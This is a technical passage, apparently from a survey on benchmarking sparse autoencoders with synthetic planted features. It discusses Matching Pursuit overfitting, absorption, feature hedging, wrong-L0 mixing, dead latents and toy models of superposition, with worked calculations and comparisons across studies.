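3. Add this dot product to the latent's activation, and subtract the matching amount of its direction from the residual: $r_{t+1} = r_t - (w_{l_t}\cdot r_t)\,w_{l_t}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $k$ picks.

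The reconstruction is the sum of everything subtracted. Training adjusts the directions to minimize the length of the final residual. The solver in the three-arrow table above follows the same procedure.

A TopK autoencoder picks all its latents in a single encoder pass, so two overlapping latents can both fire for the same part of the activation. Matching Pursuit avoids this double counting by subtracting each latent's contribution before picking the next. But each step shrinks the residual even if the latent picked represents a feature that is absent from it.

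In the small SynthSAEBench example, the parent has direction (1, 0) and child 1 has direction (0, 1). Suppose the dictionary contains only these two and only the outsider fires, at strength 4.5. Without the bias, the activation is (2.7, 3.6). Matching Pursuit picks child 1 at 3.6 and then the parent at 2.7. This reconstructs the activation perfectly, but both firings are false. A TopK autoencoder with the same directions could make the same mistake. In a large dictionary with many overlapping directions, though, Matching Pursuit gains more from such false firings than a TopK autoencoder does, because it fits each one to what the earlier ones left over.

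Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested for this by rebuilding the benchmark with 256 to 1,536 dimensions, keeping L0 at 25. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. The other four designs explained less of the variance.

This may be because picking an irrelevant latent reduces the error more when there are fewer dimensions. In 256 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.22 with any given residual, so subtracting the residual's component along that direction removes about 5% of its squared length. The reduction is about 1.7% in 768 dimensions and 0.8% in 1,536.

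Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this kind of overfitting may explain why more powerful encoders have rarely beaten the simple one. But the overfitting may depend on the narrow dictionary. Three quarters of the planted features have no latent of their own, so a good solver always has something left to fit with the wrong latents. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, with one latent per feature, a method that solved for each sample's code recovered nearly all the features. Running Matching Pursuit with 16,384 latents on SynthSAEBench would show whether the overfitting depends on dictionary width.

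### How far tuning raises the scores

A small amount of solving does seem to help a narrow dictionary. For *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), one of SynthSAEBench's creators had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, repeatedly modify and retrain the Matryoshka autoencoder. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. The final version combined five changes:

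- The encoder makes a second pass. It reads the error left by its first reconstruction, adds 0.3 times that reading to the latents' scores, and selects the active latents again. The idea comes from LISTA, a 2010 method that trains a network to imitate an iterative solver.
- L0 starts high and falls to its target during training.
- Errors of the intermediate groups no longer affect the latents in smaller groups. Each group learns only from its own error and that of the full dictionary.
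- Training sorts the latents by firing frequency before dividing them into groups.
- Samples with a large loss get slightly more weight.

Using more than three refinement passes, or learning the factor instead of fixing it at 0.3, raised explained variance but made the latents track the planted features less well. Matching Pursuit shows the same pattern.

A commenter on the post reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which leaves training unchanged. For each active latent, it subtracts the contributions of all the others from the activation and switches the latent off if too little remains along its direction. About a third of the active latents fail this check.

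This score is higher than the linear probes' score, which the post treated as a ceiling. But a probe reads each feature with one fixed weighted sum, while the commenter's method can take into account which other features are present. The two averages may also cover different features, since an autoencoder's F1 includes only the features its latents match.

The limit on MCC is harder to overcome. In the post, a 4,096-latent decoder was given the true activations and only its directions were trained. Its MCC was about 0.87. If a feature often fires together with others that have no latent, the decoder can reduce its error by tilting that feature's direction towards them. The true directions would have an MCC of 1 but reconstruct worse with the same activations. At this width, even a perfect encoder and longer training cannot close the gap between reconstruction and recovery, because the loss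 favours the wrong directions.

The author suspects that part of the improvement comes from tuning to this one dataset. Tests on language models have been inconclusive so far, and the second pass with a factor of 0.3 seems to fail on them.

### Full-width dictionaries in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues gave their dictionaries enough latents for all 3,200 planted features and set L0 to the correct value of 20. The table shows how many features passed their cosine threshold of 0.8.

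| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 297 of 3,200 (9%) |
| JumpReLU | 3 of 3,200 | 225 of 3,200 (7%) |
| Matryoshka | 1 of 3,200 | 7% to 9% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67% of the variance when features had equal frequencies and 71% when the frequencies were long-tailed. Korznikov and colleagues call this strong reconstruction, though in 100 dimensions a dictionary can easily achieve it without containing any true features. By a rough calculation, Matching Pursuit with 3,200 random directions would remove about a tenth of the remaining variance at each step and explain more than 80% after 20 steps.

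TopK's success narrows the experiment's conclusion. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Korznikov and colleagues covered only BatchTopK and JumpReLU in the main text, put TopK in an appendix, and wrote in the abstract that SAEs recover only 9% of the true features. In the later abstract, they write that three of four designs recover 7% to 9%.

BatchTopK should suit these data slightly better than TopK because it fixes only the average number of active latents, and the number of active features varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A BatchTopK autoencoder with the weights of the successful TopK autoencoder would contain almost every planted feature and should reconstruct about as well. Training did not find this solution, which points to a problem with training rather than with the loss. Tang and colleagues found that both designs recovered about 85%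 of the features on their data, so this is not a general weakness of BatchTopK.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK trains more stably on synthetic data because its selection is simpler. They also think its success is an artifact of the synthetic setting, because on a language model, a TopK autoencoder with some parts frozen at random values scores about as well as a fully trained one. These are proxy scores, so they can't show whether the trained autoencoder found the model's features.

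### Why the rankings disagree

The two studies do not conflict over TopK, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test it. They conflict over Matryoshka, which beat BatchTopK and JumpReLU in one study but not in the other. The difference in superposition is an obvious suspect, but Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and got much the same ranking as before:

| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | MMCS, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | MMCS, L0 of 100 |
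|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The data therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and dictionary width is a likelier one. A latent midway between $m$ perpendicular features has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{m}$ with each of them, so $L$ latents can give $G$ nearly perpendicular features an MMCS of at most about $\sqrt{L/G}$. With 4,096 latents on SynthSAEBench, the limit is about 0.5. If the MMCS here averages over the planted features, as recovery does in the main experiment, TopK's score of 0.825 requires at least about 11,000 latents, and these dictionaries must have been far wider than those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

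Width also changes how to read the scores. Matryoshka's MMCS of 0.309 would be close to the 0.35 of a dictionary made of the most frequent true directions if it had 4,096 latents, but it is a poor result for a dictionary with 11,000 or more.

In this rerun, the designs that reconstructed better also recovered more features, with one near-tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found nearly the reverse. The difference would make sense if a narrow dictionary can reduce its error by mixing features, while a wide one does better by learning them separately. Confirming this would require a study that varies only width.

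The two Matryoshka autoencoders also differed considerably. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used groups of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, along with the extra loss for dead latents. Their data has 128 tree roots, which are also its most frequent features, so the first group has just enough latents for the roots. Their test with deeper trees kept the 128 roots, so it doesn't show whether Matryoshka's lead depends on this match. Korznikov and colleagues put half of the latents in the first group, which gives general features much less priority. Their own data has no hierarchy for the groups to capture.

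The choice of score also matters. MMCS rose for every design when L0 went from 20 to 100, although only 34 features are active on average. If each latent stands for a different feature, about two thirds of the firings at an L0 of 100 must be false, and F1 would penalise them.

### What to hold fixed and report

A fair comparison covers a range of L0 values, because the best L0 differs between architectures and between scores. Testers should measure L0 on the evaluation data rather than rely on the training setting, since BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold after training, which can change its L0. They should report both F1 and a direction score at each L0.

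Each score should be reported with the dictionary's width, the number of planted features, and the scores of a perfect and a random dictionary of that width. Testing both a narrow dictionary and one with a latent for every feature helps explain failures.

The number of seeds depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gives a formula for comparing two autoencoders. If repeated runs of each have a standard deviation of $s$, and each average covers $S$ runs, a difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds

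$$t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

where $t$ is the critical value of Student's t-distribution. This comes to about 2.3 standard deviations for three runs and 1.5 for five. (The paper's own rounded figures, 1.6 and 1.0, are lower than its formula gives.) The runs should include new training seeds, because evaluating one trained autoencoder repeatedly measures only the noise in the evaluation. When the same audit trained four Matryoshka variants on a language model with three seeds each, every seed picked a different winner on several common metrics.

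Training every architecture for the same length is a reasonable default, but one that learns slowly may look worse than it is. Plotting recovery during training shows whether the scores have levelled off. There should also be enough training samples for the dictionary to learn the rarest features it is meant to recover, and the number needed may change with the size of the autoencoder. In their test of superposition, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scaled the number of samples with the number of dimensions to the power 0.6, which gives about 100 million samples at 256 dimensions and 300 million at 1,536.

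Tuning effort is harder to equalise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's settings to the synthetic data and wrote a new auxiliary loss for Matryoshka, while their L1 autoencoder followed a published recipe. Claude's later changes raised Matryoshka's MCC by 0.06. For comparison, MCC across the 35 autoencoders in the audit ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. A tester can give each design the same number of tuning runs and then report scores on data not used for tuning. SynthSAEBench has published variants that could provide this data, in which features fire half as often, fire 1.5 times as often, or vary more in strength.

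## Diagnosing latents that differ from the planted features

A tester can see from a low recovery score that a dictionary is wrong, but not how it is wrong. When the features are planted, the tester can compare every latent with every feature, guess the cause of the error, change one property of the data and train again to see whether the error goes away.

### Reading the cosines and the firings

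Comparing latents with planted features requires two tables. The first holds the cosines between them. If the dictionary is perfect and its latents are sorted to match the features, this table has ones on the diagonal and only the features' own overlaps elsewhere. Computing it separately for the decoder directions and the encoder weights is useful because some errors affect the two differently. If the planted directions overlap, subtracting the cosines between the features leaves only the dictionary's errors, as *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) does for one of its toy models.

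The other table records how often each latent fires for each combination of related features, such as "parent alone" and "parent with child".

| Cosines | Firings | Likely cause | Change to the data that should remove the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child's latent also points along the parent | The parent's latent is silent when the child is present | Absorption | Let the child fire without the parent, at the same overall rate |
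| Latents contain parts of features that have no latent | Some latents also respond to those features | Too few latents | Plant only as many features as there are latents |
| Latents contain parts of features that do have latents | Fewer latents fire than features are active | L0 too low | Lower the firing rates until the number of active features equals L0 |
| Some latents are mixtures, many others are correct | More latents fire than features are active | L0 too high | Raise the firing rates until the numbers match |
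| No latent is close to a certain feature | No latent detects it | The feature is too rare | Make it fire more often |
| Two latents point along one feature | Both fire for it | Duplication | Plant more features, so that no latents are to spare |
| A latent's direction looks random | It never fires | A large constant offset | Remove the offset |

The best first check is for dead latents, because they leave the dictionary with fewer working latents and can therefore also cause missing and mixed features. Removing all correlations between features is a less specific test than those in the table, because it stops mixing caused by either a narrow dictionary or a low L0.

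### Absorption

In absorption, the latent for a child feature comes to include the parent's direction, and the parent's own latent stops firing when the child is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, produced this error with four features on orthogonal directions in 50 dimensions, all firing at strength 1. One feature fired on 25% of samples and the others on 5% each. When all four fired independently, an L1 autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the rarer features fire only when the common one did, still on 5% of samples. The latents for those two features no longer matched them correctly, while the other two latents still matched theirs.

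When absorption is complete, the cosines for the pair are:

| | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent, decoder | 1 | 0 |
| Parent's latent, encoder | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Child's latent, decoder | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Child's latent, encoder | 0 | 1 |

The decoder direction of the parent's latent is perfect, so checking only the decoders would reveal no problem. The latent's encoder subtracts the child from the parent, giving 1 when the parent fires alone and 0 when both fire. When both fire, the child's latent therefore has to supply both directions.

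The reconstruction is still exact, and its L1 penalty is lower. With the true dictionary, an input that contains both features needs two latents at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. The merged latent reconstructs the same input alone. Its direction has length 1 and the two features add up to a vector of length $\sqrt2$, so its activation, and therefore the L1 penalty, is about 1.41. A TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty, but merging the two features lets it use one more active latent for another feature.

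Partial absorption pays too. Suppose the child's latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's direction. The parent's latent then fires at $1-\delta$ instead of 1 when the child is present, and the total L1 cost of the input is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so training can slide from the correct solution into full absorption without ever passing through a worse one. (Chanin and colleagues prove the same for decoder columns of any length, in which case the cost falls from 2 to 1.)

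If an absorbed child is present in 30% of the parent's firings, the parent's latent misses those firings. Its precision stays at 1, but its recall drops to 0.7 and its F1 to 0.82. If several children are absorbed and no two ever fire together, the latent misses the sum of their shares.

Matching latents to features by direction can give the merged latent misleading scores. The latent detects the child perfectly, but its direction is equally close to the parent and the child when both fire at the same strength. If the parent fires at strength 5 and the child at 4.5, the merged direction has a cosine of 0.74 with the parent and 0.67 with the child, so the latent is scored as a second detector for the parent. Its recall is then 0.3 and its F1 0.46, and the child appears to be missing. The firing table shows that the latent fires exactly when the child does.

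*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same signs on a tree of planted features. In an ordinary autoencoder, parent and child latents had similar decoder directions, and the parent latent did not fire when its children did. A Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the tree.

### When one latent replaces all the children

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a single parent latent stands in for all the children and the children get no latents. The firing table looks quite different in this case, because the parent's latent fires every time the parent feature is present, but no latent shows which child is present.

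In their data, each child's direction is a shared parent direction of length one plus a private part of length $\alpha$, perpendicular to everything else. Suppose $k$ children are active and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate child latents reconstruct the input exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. The parent latent alone costs $\lambda$, plus an error of $\alpha^2k$ for the private parts that it leaves out. The parent latent is cheaper when

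$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and three active children, the threshold is 1.5. With only one active child, there is no threshold, because both options use one latent and only the child's latent is exact. Mutually exclusive siblings, like those in SynthSAEBench, should therefore not cause this error as long as there are enough latents for every feature.

The formula matched the observed switch to within 6% in all 30 synthetic settings. This is limited evidence, because the check only computed the losses of the same two options sample by sample, without training any autoencoders. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders, the switch came within one step of the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings. The other four settings all had 16 children, and their dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the private parts.

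### Mixing in dictionaries that are too narrow

A dictionary with too few latents should ideally represent some features properly and ignore the rest. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that it often blends them instead, an error they call hedging. Their smallest experiment has two features on orthogonal directions, both of strength 1, and an L1 autoencoder with a single latent. Feature 1 fires on 25% of samples. Only the firing pattern of feature 2 changes:

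| Relation | Feature 2 fires when feature 1 is on | Feature 2 fires when feature 1 is off | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Feature 1 only |
| Child of feature 1 | 20% | never | Feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2, unless the penalty is high |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

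In the independent case, the decoder bias contained feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, which is the feature's average strength over all samples and so the best constant guess. Knowing whether feature 1 is on would not improve that guess. In the other cases, the two features are correlated, so this knowledge would help, and the latent's direction shifts to reflect the correlation.

The gain is easy to calculate for a parent and child if the autoencoder has no bias and uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. Let the parent fire alone on 30% of samples and with the child on another 10%. If the latent's direction is at an angle $\theta$ from the parent towards the child, the expected squared error is

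$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

A latent that represents only the parent has an error of 0.1, because it misses the child. The minimum error is 0.070, at an angle of 17 degrees. For the firing rates in the table, the same calculation gives a child component 0.24 times as large as the parent component, close to the ratio of one quarter that training produced.

A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing only for positively correlated features. With these features, a mixed latent also fires when feature 2 appears alone, and the penalty discourages those extra firings. A child feature never appears without its parent, and a negative component does not make the latent fire more often, so the penalty does not discourage the mixing in those cases.

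Adding a second latent is the decisive control. For both the positively and the negatively correlated features, the autoencoder then recovered the two directions perfectly, even with a low penalty. For the parent and child, a second latent would replace mixing with absorption. Testers can tell these two errors apart by looking at the encoder of the parent's latent, where the child's component is positive under mixing and negative under absorption. Mixing also changes encoder and decoder alike, while absorption makes them differ. (Zhang and colleagues describe hedging as a mismatch between encoder and decoder, which is the reverse of how the term's inventors use it.)

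Mixing and absorption can also mask each other by cancelling out. Chanin and colleagues trained Matryoshka autoencoders on a parent with three children, putting the parent's latent in its own group. That group is in effect a one-latent dictionary, so it mixes in the children, while the full dictionary absorbs them. When the group's loss had a weight of 0.25 relative to the full loss, the opposite components nearly cancelled and the latents looked almost perfect. This worked because the children were equally common. When the children were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's firings, no single weight cancelled everything. At the best weight the researchers found, the most common child was still slightly mixed into the parent's latent and the rarest was slightly absorbed.

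### Wrong directions from a wrong L0

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. In the smaller toy model in *Sparse but Wrong*, five features on orthogonal directions each fire on 40% of samples, so two are active on average. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, so that any change had to come from the loss rather than from a poor initialization. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a component of feature 0, but none of one another's features.

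The extra component was negative when the correlation was −0.4 and absent when there was no correlation. The latents hardly resembled the features when L0 was below about 1.7.

Suppose latent $i$ fires at strength $m_i$ while feature $j$ is active at strength $m_j$, but feature $j$'s own latent was not selected to fire. Tilting latent $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards feature $j$ changes the squared error on that sample from $m_j^2$ to about $m_j^2 - 2\varepsilon m_i m_j$. On samples where feature $j$ is absent, or where its own latent fires, the tilt increases the error only by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, the decrease is always larger than the increase, so the true dictionary is not even a local minimum.

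This proof does not quite explain the experiment. Because the strengths are positive, it predicts a positive tilt whatever the correlation, so the paper's remark that the product changes sign for negatively correlated features can't be right. The decoder bias, which the proof leaves out, probably explains the discrepancy. A bias can supply the average missing amount of feature $j$, so the tilt only has to correct for how far the missing amount differs from that average when latent $i$ fires. This difference has the same sign as the correlation.

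The larger model has 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder again learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, all the latents were wrong, and those for the most common features were worst. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct. The wrong dictionary learned at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would favor the wrong one.

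A tester who suspects that L0 was too low should retrain from scratch rather than raise L0 and continue training. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually raised L0 from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong, whereas lowering it from 20 to 11 gave the correct features.

They also propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which doesn't require knowing the planted features. Latents that share a component of the same feature point in more similar directions, which raises the average. On the 50-feature data, the average was lowest at an L0 of 11. When the features were squeezed into 40 dimensions, the minimum was only roughly at the correct L0. Absorption also raises the average, because a merged latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its parent's latent, so a high average isn't enough to identify the cause.

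A dictionary can be too narrow and also have the wrong L0. With 25 latents for the same 50 features, the latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features, but they still contained parts of the other 25. When a dictionary is narrow, the tester should compare its L0 with the average number active among the features it has room for, and expect some mixing even when the two match.

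### Missing and duplicated features

A missing feature has no latent noticeably closer to it than a random direction would be. This mostly happens to rare features because leaving them out adds less to the loss. If the bias supplies a feature's average, leaving the feature out adds about $p(1-p)c^2$ to the squared error, where $p$ is its firing probability and $c$ its strength. For the most common feature in SynthSAEBench this is 6.0, and for the rarest it is 0.008, about 750 times less. The one-latent experiment shows that a missing feature can still leave a trace in the decoder bias, so the bias is worth including in the table of cosines.

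Rarity is one possible reason a dictionary misses planted features, and making all features equally frequent tests for it. When Korznikov and colleagues did this, TopK recovered nearly every feature, so rarity explained its earlier misses. BatchTopK recovered even fewer features than before, so something other than rarity was limiting its recovery.

Duplicated latents are the opposite problem. Two latents with the same direction can each fire at half strength, which gives the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty as one latent at full strength, so the penalty doesn't discourage duplicates. In a TopK autoencoder, a duplicate that fires takes up a slot that another feature could have used.

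The uniqueness score that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report on SynthSAEBench drops when latents share a feature, which can result from either duplication or absorption. In absorption, the child's latent may lie closer to the parent feature than to the child, so it lowers the score as a duplicate would. Duplicates fire on the same samples, whereas the parent's latent and the child's latent fire on different ones.

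### Dead latents from a constant offset

As explained in the section on feature statistics, latents that point away from a large average activation start out dead, with a negative score on every input. Simon and colleagues study what happens next on data with 100 random feature directions in 50 dimensions. Exactly five features are active on each sample, with strengths of at least 0.5. They add a constant to one coordinate and vary its size so that $\gamma$, the length of the mean relative to the spread of the activations, ranges from about 1 to 50. The TopK autoencoder has 100 latents and $k=5$, so its width and L0 are both correct.

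In a TopK autoencoder, a second group of latents get positive scores but never make the top $k$, because the latents best aligned with the offset win on every input. For large offsets, the total share of latents that are dead at the start is about

$$\Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of latents and $C \approx 4.26$, as before. With $k=5$ and $n=100$, $t_k$ is 1.64. At $\gamma = 20$ the formula gives 92% dead, of which 42 percentage points are latents with only negative scores. As the offset grows, the total approaches 95%, and only five latents ever fire.

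Training revives the two groups at very different speeds. At $\gamma = 20$, latents that had only lost the competition recovered within about 200,000 steps, as the winners' activations shrank. Latents with negative scores can recover only as the decoder bias learns the offset, and they never did when Simon and colleagues froze the bias. When the bias was trained, it reached about 99% of the offset within 200,000 steps for $\gamma$ up to 5, but only about 90% after two million steps at $\gamma = 20$, and 50% to 70% at $\gamma$ of 30 or more. At these largest offsets, 75% to 90% of the latents were still dead at the end of training.

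The revival also kills some latents, which fall below zero as the winning latents shrink. At $\gamma = 20$ these new deaths offset about half of the revivals, and from $\gamma = 30$ they offset nearly all of them. The total number of dead latents can therefore stay almost constant while many latents die and revive, so it helps to count deaths and revivals separately.

At $\gamma = 40$, the ordinary autoencoder reached an MMCS of 0.38. A hundred random directions in 50 dimensions would score about 0.35, so the autoencoder had learned almost nothing about the planted features. Starting the bias at the average activation raised the score to 0.97 and left almost no dead latents, with the same features, firings and autoencoder size. If latents still die after this change, the offset was not the only cause. Simon and colleagues point to a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty as other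 possible causes.

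## Testing dictionaries on trained toy models of superposition

Most dictionary tests on trained toy models use the model of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses feature values $x$ into a narrow layer $h = Wx$ and reconstructs them as $\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$. Column $i$ of $W$ is therefore the hidden direction of feature $i$.

### How the toy model stores features

The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden dimension. The model can keep feature 1 and give up feature 2, with $W = (1, 0)$, or store the two as opposites, with $W = (1, -1)$. As opposites they give $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the outputs are $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. As with the three arrows, the outputs are exact if only one feature is on. If both are on, each output is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. Let each feature fire with probability $p$, at a strength drawn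 uniformly between 0 and 1, and let both matter equally. The expected squared errors are then

$$\text{keep one: } \frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4} \qquad\qquad \text{opposites: } \frac{p^2}{3}$$

In the first option, the bias supplies the lost feature's average value. Storing the two features in opposite directions gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below 4/7, and about 19 times lower at $p = 0.05$. Elhage and colleagues found that trained models switch abruptly between these arrangements as sparsity and importance change.

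With more features, the columns form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues describe them by the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is column $i$ scaled to length one. It is 1/2 for a pair of opposites, 2/3 for a triangle, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/4 for a tetrahedron. In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features still clustered at these values, because the layer had split into small groups that lie in perpendicular subspaces.

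The layout also depends on which features fire together. Features that never fire together tend to point in opposite directions. Features $a$ and $b$ that always fire together end up perpendicular if the model has enough room and close together if it has less. If it has room for only one of them, it stores the combination $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and loses the difference.

### Input features or hidden directions

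In that last case, the experimenter planted two features, but the hidden layer has one direction for both. A dictionary that finds this direction describes the layer correctly but does not recover the inputs. Hand-made mixtures avoid this ambiguity, and the 2022 paper on synthetic tests saw little to gain from trained directions.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* shows how much the choice of ground truth can affect a dictionary's score. Its toy model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions, and each feature is 10% less important than the one before. Training shrank the columns of the 10 least important features to almost zero. A perfect dictionary would therefore recover all 22 directions in the layer, but only 69% of the input features. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025), correlations likewise fall towards zero for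 features that the toy model does not represent.

The toy model also needs enough training before its columns can be used as ground truth. With 20 features and 20 dimensions, every feature should get its own dimension. After 1,500 steps, about 82% of the features in the sparsest setting still shared dimensions, and after 8,000 steps none did. Rare features appear in few batches, so their columns take longer to converge.

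On the 32-feature model, TopK autoencoders with 128 latents and $k=4$ recovered all 22 directions in each of three runs. A direction counted as recovered if its absolute cosine with a learned direction was at least 0.90. L1 autoencoders with a similar L0 recovered 77%. At $k=13$, TopK recovered only 11%, the same as 128 random directions in 8 dimensions would. Eight well-chosen latents can reconstruct any activation in 8 dimensions, so a limit of 13 active latents hardly restricts the dictionary.

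Pairs of opposite features complicate the scoring. In a later run at $k=4$, features 1 and 8 pointed in opposite directions, and the same latent was the closest match for both. It fired whenever feature 1 was present and never for feature 8, yet the absolute cosine counted both as recovered. A latent with non-negative activations cannot reconstruct feature 8 from feature 1's direction. Two features in the run had matches that never fired for them, and leaving both out of the reconstruction would add about 0.03 to the squared error, three times the total error reported for this setting. Other latents must therefore have reconstructed them, and matching by signed cosine would probably have found those latents. The paper instead concludes that the dictionary learned one latent for the whole axis and that better training would not help.

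Other studies use the same toy model with different ground truths. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the targets are mechanisms in the weights, one matrix per column of $W$, instead of directions in the activations. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates only the number of features. It computes each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation and takes $e^{H}$, where $H = -\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$ is the entropy of the shares. When measured through autoencoders on toy models, this count had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. However, the count can be correct even if the latents are wrong, because four equally active latents give a count of 4 regardless of their directions.

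### The composed-features experiment

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an L1 autoencoder learns common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. The data imitate objects that have a colour and a shape, such as a green circle. Every sample contains exactly one of two colours, $x_1$ or $x_2$, and one of two shapes, $y_1$ or $y_2$, and the four pairs are equally common. Each feature that is present has a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In one version of the data the colour and the shape have the same strength, and in another their strengths are independent.

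The toy model had two hidden dimensions. It stored the two colours as opposites on one axis and the two shapes as opposites on a perpendicular axis. The researchers were surprised to see any superposition, since each feature fires on half of the samples. But the two colours never occur together, and neither do the two shapes, so a ReLU can recover all four strengths exactly from the hidden activation $(x_1 - x_2,\ y_1 - y_2)$.

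They then trained L1 autoencoders with four latents on the hidden layer, fixing each decoder direction at length one. The loss was the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared length of the hidden activation, plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' activations.

- With equal strengths, most latents pointed between the axes, at pairs such as $x_2$ with $y_1$. Of the five autoencoders trained at $\lambda = 0.3$, only one found even a single true feature.
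- With independent strengths, the latents pointed almost exactly along the diagonals at nearly every setting.
- In a third version, 75% of the samples contained only one feature. More of the best autoencoders then found the true features, but many still did not.

Changing the penalty did not solve the problem. Anders and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1, each with five learning rates. With independent strengths, some runs with a low penalty and a high learning rate found true features, but other runs at the same settings found pairs and had a lower loss.

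They also tried penalising similarity between decoder directions. Penalising the average cosine changed nothing, because four directions in a cross have the same cosines however the cross is rotated. Penalising the absolute cosines gave either the same diagonals or duplicate latents. A duplicate has absolute cosines of 1, 0 and 0 with the other three latents. To reach an unused direction, it would have to pass through a point where all three cosines are 0.71, which raises the penalty from 1 to 2.1, so it stays a duplicate.

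The post did not vary the width. Anders wrote in the comments that larger dictionaries on larger sets of features got stuck less often in preliminary runs.

### Was the dictionary wrong?

One commenter called the result a success, arguing that the hidden activations contain no information about the axes the researchers had in mind and that the autoencoder found four directions that describe the data equally well. Another argued that the diagonals are the better description because they need smaller activations. As in absorption, one merged latent has an L1 penalty of $\sqrt2A$, compared with $2A$ for two separate latents at strength $A$.

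The same calculation works for all three versions of the data. If the activation's coordinates have sizes $a$ and $b$, the true features cost $a+b$ and the diagonals cost $\sqrt2\max(a,b)$. The average costs, assuming perfect reconstruction and the same cross-shaped layout, are:

| Data | True features | Diagonal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Colour and shape, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
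| 75% single features, independent strengths | 0.63 | 0.77 |

With equal strengths, every activation lies on a diagonal, so the pairs are a fair description. Anders accepted this and wrote that that dataset's true features were not the ones the researchers had claimed.

When the strengths are independent, the axes do leave a trace. The activations fill a square whose sides run parallel to the axes, and independent component analysis, which looks for independent signals, could find them. (The data vary equally in all directions, so the diagonals are not the principal components, contrary to the second commenter's claim.) The autoencoder learned the diagonals because they give a slightly lower L1 penalty, and it missed features that another method could have recovered.

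When most samples contain a single feature, learning the true features gives a lower loss than learning pairs, so autoencoders that still learned pairs had not minimized their loss. Demian Till, whose earlier post had prompted the experiment, noticed a similar failure with equal strengths, where few runs reached the diagonals exactly although these should be optimal. Till suspected that autoencoders get stuck easily in so few dimensions.

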